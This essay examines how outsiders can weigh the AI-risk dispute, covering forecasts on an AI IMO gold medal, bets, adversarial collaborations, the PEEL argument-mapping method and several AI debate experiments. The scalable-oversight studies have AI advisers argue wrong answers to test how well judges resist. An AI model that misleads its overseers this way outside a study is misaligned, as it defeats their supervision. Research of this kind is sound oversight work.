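Christiano and Yudkowsky did find a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which high school students work on six problems over two days. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would earn a gold medal, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for the gold medal, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. The two staked only their credibility, though people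 often call this a bet.

Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16%, and Christiano put it at 8%. An outsider who had trusted them equally should therefore trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if an AI won gold. If none did, the outsider should trust Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92 to 84). A commenter thought the twofold update was far too large, since neither man had put much work into the question, and Christiano largely accepted this. Each forecast reflected a few hours' thought, and the man with the better general theory of AI could still have made the worse forecast.

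In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had each solved five of that year's six IMO problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true. Neither system solved Problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's rule, according to *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress.

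So Yudkowsky won, but he too had thought an AI gold medal unlikely. Someone who hears only the result could easily think he had predicted it. After Christiano published the forecasts in 2022, a commenter set up a market on the website Manifold, where people bet play money on the outcome. One trader thought a probability of 58% was far too high and bet it down to 40%, which was still far above both men's forecasts.

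Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to around 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to around 50%. These are much larger commitments than any the Munk debaters made. He also said in advance that the result would test his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and would be little evidence about whether AI progress is continuous in areas where many people are investing.

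He returned to the subject before the 2025 contest, on the page of the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* In 2021 he had at first thought a gold medal by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his forecast within a week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. No AI had improved in the meantime, so he thought his original error had little to do with AI. He had been a contestant himself, and suspected that people overestimate how hard their own specialty is. But he admitted that progress in mathematics had been faster than he expected, near the 90th percentile of his forecast.

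Christiano had written down most of this explanation beforehand, as Kahneman's protocol requires, and he didn't use it to avoid conceding. Otherwise it could look like one of the clever explanations that Kahneman noticed people producing after an unwelcome result.

The way the gold medal came about also complicates the verdict. Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem-proving program would get lucky in a year with easy problems. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Language models won the gold, which he hadn't expected, but the problem they missed was a very hard one in combinatorics. (AI has since gone far beyond school competitions, so this was not a lasting limit.)

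Epoch AI thought the contest revealed little about new abilities, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was one of only three since 2000 to receive the top difficulty rating. If the fifth problem had been harder, the same models might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have won.

After the result, one LessWrong commenter wrote that they had lost track of what the two men had originally disagreed about. The forecasts had a clear outcome, but an outsider would have to go back to the 2021 discussions to know what it meant for the danger from AI.

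### What a bet adds

A bet adds a date, a criterion and a stake to an opinion. Agreeing on the criterion can take the most work. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano spelled out that an AI would have four and a half hours for each day's problems and would get no partial credit. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. Traders on the Manifold page still disagreed about whether solving the previous year's problems would count. Christiano and Yudkowsky had sometimes said "by the end of 2025" and sometimes "before the contest", and Christiano estimated that the later deadline would have raised his forecast from 8% to 10%.

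Having to bet money discourages people from making claims they don't believe. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a LessWrong user announced a bet with Michael Vassar, which a third person would decide if the two couldn't agree on the result. Vassar had asked the user how to turn winning such bets "into people actually updating". The loser pays whether or not the result makes them, or anyone watching, more worried about AI.

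Since nobody could collect on a bet after human extinction, one solution is for the skeptic to pay first. For example, a skeptic might give $100 now to a worried person, who promises to pay back $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan have made a small bet of this kind.

For the worried person, this is a loan at about 7.2% interest. If a bank would lend them the same $100 at 5%, they would owe only $163 after ten years, and the bank couldn't collect after human extinction either, so the bank loan is the better deal however likely they think extinction is. Refusing the bet doesn't show that someone secretly thinks the world is safe, and accepting it may only show that they want to make a public point or can't borrow cheaply. The skeptic also has to trust that someone who expects the world to end will save enough to repay the money.

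Long bets also tie up money that people could use elsewhere. A trader complained about this on the Olympiad question, even though it had less than four years to run.

### Amateur attempts

Ordinary readers have also tried to write joint articles with people they disagree with, in adversarial collaboration contests that Alexander ran on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. Someone who looked back at the 2019 contest found that coordinating with a partner took a lot of work and that "lots of teams dropped out", and recommended giving teams a template. The published entries came only from teams that finished, which may have been the ones whose members disagreed least or got on best.

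That recollection appears in the comments under an Effective Altruism Forum post, *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*. The post's writer, a self-described outsider, couldn't tell exactly where the two sides disagreed or by how much. They wanted a leading AI safety researcher and a skeptic to write something together and try to reach a joint belief. They worried that this would fail if either person only wanted to prove the other wrong, or if the arguments relied so heavily on thought experiments that no evidence could settle them.

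The post also expressed the hope that collaborating with someone respected in the field would make concern about extinction more legitimate. This is understandable, but it gives a skeptic a reason to decline, because just taking part would help the other side.

One commenter thought the main difficulty would be finding a skeptic who cared enough to do the work and knew the opposing arguments well. The Asterisk article shows that critics of people concerned about AI risk will sometimes do the work, though Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label "AI skeptics" and wrote about AI's effects in general.

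Another commenter objected that no single person could represent the skeptics, since people such as LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have different reasons for doubt. LeCun and Mitchell had differed in the same way at the Munk Debate. The commenter suggested instead building a public record of the arguments, where readers could look up the replies to each point and the replies to those. Volunteers could add the skeptics' published arguments without waiting for a skeptic to join, but the skeptics would not have confirmed that the record represented them fairly.

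## Experiments on what listeners and readers learn

Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen understood one another's views better after their workshop. An outsider wants a better estimate of the risk, which is harder to get and measure. Researchers can check whether listeners moved closer to the truth only when somebody knows the truth, so most of the experiments are about subjects far from AI risk.

A good argument for debate is that an opponent can often spot what an expert has left out when a listener can't, and has every reason to mention it. If exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, the speaker with the right answer should have an advantage, even before a judge who would never have found the mistake alone. In 2018, AI safety researchers proposed using this advantage to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, which is why the debaters in these experiments are usually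 AI models.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Each question came with the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which had access to the story, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. A separate tool marked every quotation that matched the text, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those quotations.

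In other sessions, a single model acted as an adviser, arguing for one answer and replying to questions. Half the time it argued for the wrong answer, and the judge had no way of knowing when.

Judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. In earlier work, people who had the full text scored 89% on questions from the same collection, though they would probably have done better on the clear-cut questions that Khan and colleagues selected.

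One worry about the Munk Debate was that a team could win with a bad but persuasive argument. Khan and colleagues tested a similar problem with AI judges. They made the debaters more persuasive by generating many versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. The judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. When they did the same for single advisers, the judges became less accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill does less harm when both sides have it.

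Judges also made mistakes for different reasons. With a single adviser, they most often went wrong because they failed to get the key quotations out of a model arguing for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same problem in an earlier experiment with human advisers, who often obscured the relevant evidence. In debates, judges usually went wrong because the model with the right answer argued badly.

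### When debate stops helping

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on stories that only the debaters had read, and also on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the debaters had no hidden text but were more capable than the judge. All the judges were AI models. On every task, they did better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. But when the judges had the same information as the debaters, they did little or no better after a debate than when they answered alone.

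Kenton and colleagues note that debate can easily outperform a single adviser that is wrong half the time. They also let the adviser choose which answer to argue for, which is closer to what a real expert does. The judges then found the adviser equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. They were much better at noticing a wrong choice in debates where one side chose its answer.

The AI risk dispute resembles both kinds of task. LeCun and Tegmark have access to much the same published research but disagree about what follows from it. An outsider hasn't read that research, so they could still learn new facts from a debate.

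Two later experiments used human judges who already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical views to judge whether claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks block viruses. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o, which could cite scientific sources.

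In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known developments in science and technology. They made sure about half of their 507 participants began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. In the basic version, each participant read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

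| Share of judges who were right | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories (Khan and colleagues) | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The gains are smaller, but still present, when people start with an opinion. In the COVID-19 experiment, only 49% of judges who started with the right answer kept it when an adviser wrongly disagreed with them. People with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 23% of sessions with an adviser, but in only 9% of debates. Among people with skeptical views, debate came out ahead of the adviser, 69.0% to 64.3%, although a difference that size could be chance.

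The result for science and technology is harder to interpret because the judges who read a debate began at 41%, which is worse than guessing. If the debate had only confused them into answering at random, their score would still have risen to about 50%. This drift toward fifty-fifty, which a commenter suspected at the Munk Debate, could account for more than half of the gain. The final percentages are consistent with 53 correct answers from 92 people after a debate and 39 from 80 after an adviser. With groups that small, even the difference between the two final scores could be luck.

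Another group in the same experiment makes confusion a less likely explanation. These participants read a debate before discussing it with each other, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after reading it, which random guessing would not produce. The improvement was no longer statistically significant once Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run. The discussion did not raise accuracy further. Weighting several people's votes by their confidence worked better, at 65%.

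An outsider short of time might ask an AI model to judge the debate instead. In the same study, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop may have been due to chance. Both models did better than the human judges, mostly because they could already answer many of the questions.

### An adviser who is usually right

In all three experiments in the table, the adviser was wrong half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead gave 192 people an AI adviser that was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each person answered four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. Half of the participants read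 the model's arguments for both answers before they started questioning it.

Reading both sides didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. Participants who read both were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. The arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong, because they made people less willing to follow it. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs confirming. The participants who read both sides also gave slightly worse probability estimates.

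The value of hearing an opponent depends on how often the lone expert is wrong. A person with a question about contract law can look up the expert's record and decide whether to defer, but no expert has such a record on AI extinction. Bengio and LeCun disagree about it, so they can't both be right most of the time. Experiments with an unreliable adviser therefore model the outsider's position better, even if such an adviser is an easy standard for debate to beat.

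### Questions without an answer key

All these judges had advantages that the Munk Debate audience lacked, most importantly evidence they could trust. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story in which that answer was right. The COVID-19 debaters could cite journal articles. Some claims about AI risk have such sources, including safety test results, but much of the argument is about systems that nobody has built.

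The researchers also chose questions with one correct answer and removed the ambiguous ones. The motion at the Munk Debate, by contrast, meant different things to different people. If one side says 20% and the other says 0.12%, the best estimate may be 3%, but a judge who has to pick a winner can't choose it.

In most of the experiments, both debaters were copies of the same model, so neither side had the better speaker. The four people at the Munk Debate differed in skill, fame and how reasonable they sounded. If the stronger speakers are on the wrong side, being right may not be enough for the other side to persuade the audience.

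A single quotation can settle a question about a story, but Lewis expects a thoughtful person's belief about AI risk to rest on a dozen considerations. Debating such a belief would take much longer, and even then there might be no single decisive exchange.

### Seventeen hours on the origin of COVID-19

A debate held in late 2023 dealt with some of these problems. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, had founded Rootclaim to estimate probabilities for disputed claims. According to *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins*, Rootclaim put the probability that the virus escaped from a laboratory at 89%. Wilf offered to stake $100,000 on such conclusions against anyone who would debate him before judges acceptable to both sides.

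Scott Alexander describes the debate in *Practically-A-Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Peter Miller, a commenter on the blog whom Alexander had never heard of, agreed to debate and argued that the virus had spread naturally from animals. The two sides debated for 17 hours over three rounds. They exchanged slides before each round and answered written questions from the two judges. Each judge could decide for a laboratory origin, a natural origin, or neither, and each judge's decision was worth $50,000.

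After losing to Miller, Wilf wrote in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024) that he had tried to be fair to the other hypothesis and so had never called any piece of evidence extremely unlikely under it, while Miller had offered extreme numbers. He said that when the judges couldn't tell who was right, they settled on something like an average, which favored whoever had made the more extreme claim.

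An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose Wilf says a piece of evidence favors a laboratory leak by 5 to 1, and Miller says it favors a natural origin by 500 to 1. A judge who can't decide between them might take the geometric mean of the odds, as FRI does when two forecasters disagree. The square root of 500/5 is 10, so the judge would count the evidence as 10 to 1 for a natural origin. If Miller had said only 5 to 1 for a natural origin, the claims would have canceled out.

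The problem affects any judge who averages, and it could be severe on AI risk, where one side may give a probability of one in a million. But it may not have decided this debate. Wilf thought of it after losing, when Kahneman would have expected him to be most inventive, and the judges may have had better reasons for their decision.

Even readers of a long, careful account misunderstood Miller's numbers. Alexander had made fun of some very extreme odds that Miller had given, and many people held them against Miller. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander told readers that Miller had convinced him the odds were entirely a joke, and he took the blame for people's reaction.

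For an outsider, a verdict from judges who have studied the evidence for weeks should count for more than an audience vote after one evening of debate. But it is still only the opinion of two people, and there is no known correct answer to check it against.

Finding judges for a debate on AI risk could also be difficult, because someone who knows enough about AI to follow 17 hours of argument about extinction probably already has an opinion. Wilf accepted a similar offer from the anti-vaccine campaigner Steve Kirsch, and the two spent a year failing to agree on who should judge. Alexander wanted to bet against Wilf on vitamin D, but they couldn't agree on terms either.

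### Feeling more certain

Nobody checked the answers of the Harvard audience that heard Soares in March 2026. Its median estimate of the risk rose from the band around 50% to the band around 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Because the survey offered seven broad bands, a few people crossing a boundary could move the median by 20 points.

Kestin and Soares found that, before the event, people who knew the arguments well and people who barely knew them gave similar estimates. Afterwards, those who had known less gave higher estimates than those who had known more.

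The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%, and those who raised their estimate also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs rather than just becoming confused. They may be right, but people can also become more confident without learning anything true. In the COVID-19 experiment, among people with mainstream views who began wrong and stayed wrong, confidence rose about twice as much after hearing a single adviser as after a debate.

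High confidence did indicate accuracy in the experiments where the debaters had to answer each other. When people were at least 75% confident in their judgment after a debate about a story, they were right 94% of the time. The Harvard event, where Kestin questioned Soares, falls somewhere between a debate and a single adviser, so the audience's confidence may or may not indicate accuracy.

### What readers of a joint article might learn

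No participants in these experiments read an adversarial collaboration. A fair comparison would randomly assign outsiders to read the Asterisk article, watch the Munk Debate, or read one essay from each side, and give each group the same amount of time.

Researchers couldn't grade people's answers about extinction, but they could test whether people know what each camp believes, because those answers can be checked. For example, they could ask whether the skeptics in FRI's 2023 project expect AI to outperform people in most fields by 2100. The skeptics do, with a median probability of 90%, but someone who has only watched a debate would probably get this wrong. A reader who can predict what both camps will say at least knows what they disagree about. Researchers could also ask how much readers trust each source, though trust is only useful if the source deserves it.

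### A map made from podcasts

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) present PEEL, a method that uses language models to extract people's reasoning from what they have already said in public, so an outsider may not need the disputants to cooperate. They applied it to almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, many of them with AI researchers and technology executives.

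The models first summarize what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then separately break each summary into conclusions and the premises that support them, and a third compares their work and writes the final version. The models label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. For 76% of the conclusions, they also had to supply premises that the guest left unstated.

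PEEL then pairs every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one and looks for premises that can't both be true. If settling one clash would also settle others, it counts as their root. The two speakers need never have met. (In 40 of the pairs on existential risk, both conclusions came from the same person, and the researchers left these out.)

One comparison is between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligent AI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. PEEL found three root disagreements:

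- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether many good AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable
- whether the historical pattern in which people find countermeasures to new technologies applies when there is no second chance

Four more disagreements depended on the question of gradual improvement. LeCun and Tegmark had disagreed on the same question at the Munk Debate, which suggests that PEEL identifies real points of disagreement.

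For existential risk as a whole, Koçak and colleagues compared what the two sides talk about with what they disagree about:

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides mostly disagree about what will happen and what will cause it. They rarely disagree about whether extinction would be bad or what AI can do today. The same method gave a different result on whether AI companions are good for people, where values accounted for about a third of the disagreements.

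Some of the labels are debatable. PEEL classifies LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement about countermeasures as factual, but they could agree on every historical example and still differ on whether the pattern will continue. A different label would move this disagreement to another row of the table.

Two doctoral students checked the extraction. They accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation and found nothing invented. But they compared the chains with summaries written by language models, so they couldn't have noticed anything the summaries had left out. They also checked only what each speaker had argued, which is easier to judge than where two speakers disagree.

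### How much of the map it provides

Koçak and colleagues claim that PEEL gives a bystander "much of the same map" as adversarial collaboration while using far fewer resources. They base this on FRI's 2023 project, which also found that the disagreement was mainly about forecasts and causes and had little to do with morality.

The claim holds up at that level of detail. PEEL also has some advantages over FRI's report. It covers many more people and names them, so a reader can follow LeCun's argument from start to finish, and it doesn't take eight weeks of anyone's time.

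FRI's most useful results came from asking people for probabilities they hadn't already given in public. Without those probabilities, nobody can calculate a question's value of information (VOI), and a root disagreement in PEEL may not be a crux for either speaker. If LeCun learned that AI won't improve gradually, he might still have other reasons to expect engineers to control it.

FRI also found disagreements within each camp, such as over what explosive economic growth would mean. Few podcast guests volunteer these disagreements, so they would be hard to extract from interviews no matter how good the models were.

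The podcast's guests also differed from the people in FRI's two groups. The guests' most common optimistic argument was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, so an outsider who relied on PEEL might conclude that the dispute is mainly about whether AI will become very powerful. FRI's two groups mostly agreed on that question, at least for 2100, and disagreed about what would happen afterwards.

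The claim also covers bystanders, but Koçak and colleagues report no test in which bystanders used the map. A catalog of 70 causal arguments about existential risk, 38 from one side and 32 from the other, could inform outsiders or could just tire them.

### Using forecasts to weigh the two camps

An outsider who knows both camps' probabilities can combine them into a single estimate, which neither a debate nor PEEL makes possible. FRI's concerned group finished at 20% and its skeptics at 0.12%, so someone who has no idea whom to trust and weights the two groups equally would arrive at about 10%.

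Suppose, for illustration, that the concerned group had given some event a 70% chance of happening by 2030, the skeptics had given it 20%, and it happens. The outsider multiplies each group's weight of one half by the probability that group gave the event. This gives 35 to 10, so the new weights are 78% and 22%. The new blend is 78% of the concerned group's 20% plus 22% of the skeptics' 0.12%, or about 16%.

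If the event doesn't happen, the outsider uses 30% and 80% instead. The weights become 27 to 73, and the blended risk falls to about 5.5%.

This calculation assumes that a group that is right about 2030 is more likely to be right about 2100. The 2022 tournament found no such relationship, although it couldn't have detected a weak one. An outsider who doubts the relationship can shrink the adjustment. For example, replacing the concerned group's 3.5-to-1 advantage in forecast accuracy with its square root gives weights of about 65 to 35 and a risk of 13%. If there is no relationship, the risk stays at 10%.

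The calculation also assumes that neither group changes its own forecast when the event happens. If the event is a warning sign that moves the concerned group to 25% and the skeptics to 1%, the blend rises to almost 20%. If it is good news that the concerned group predicted, such as a breakthrough in safety research, that group might drop to 10%. The blend would then be about 8%, lower than at the start, even though the outsider now trusts the concerned group more. Distinguishing these cases requires conditional forecasts, which FRI collected.

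The starting weights matter more than either assumption. The skeptics' 0.12% adds almost nothing to the blend, so the result is roughly 20% multiplied by the weight the outsider gives the concerned group. An outsider who initially gave that group a weight of 10% would start at about 2% and reach about 6% after the same event.
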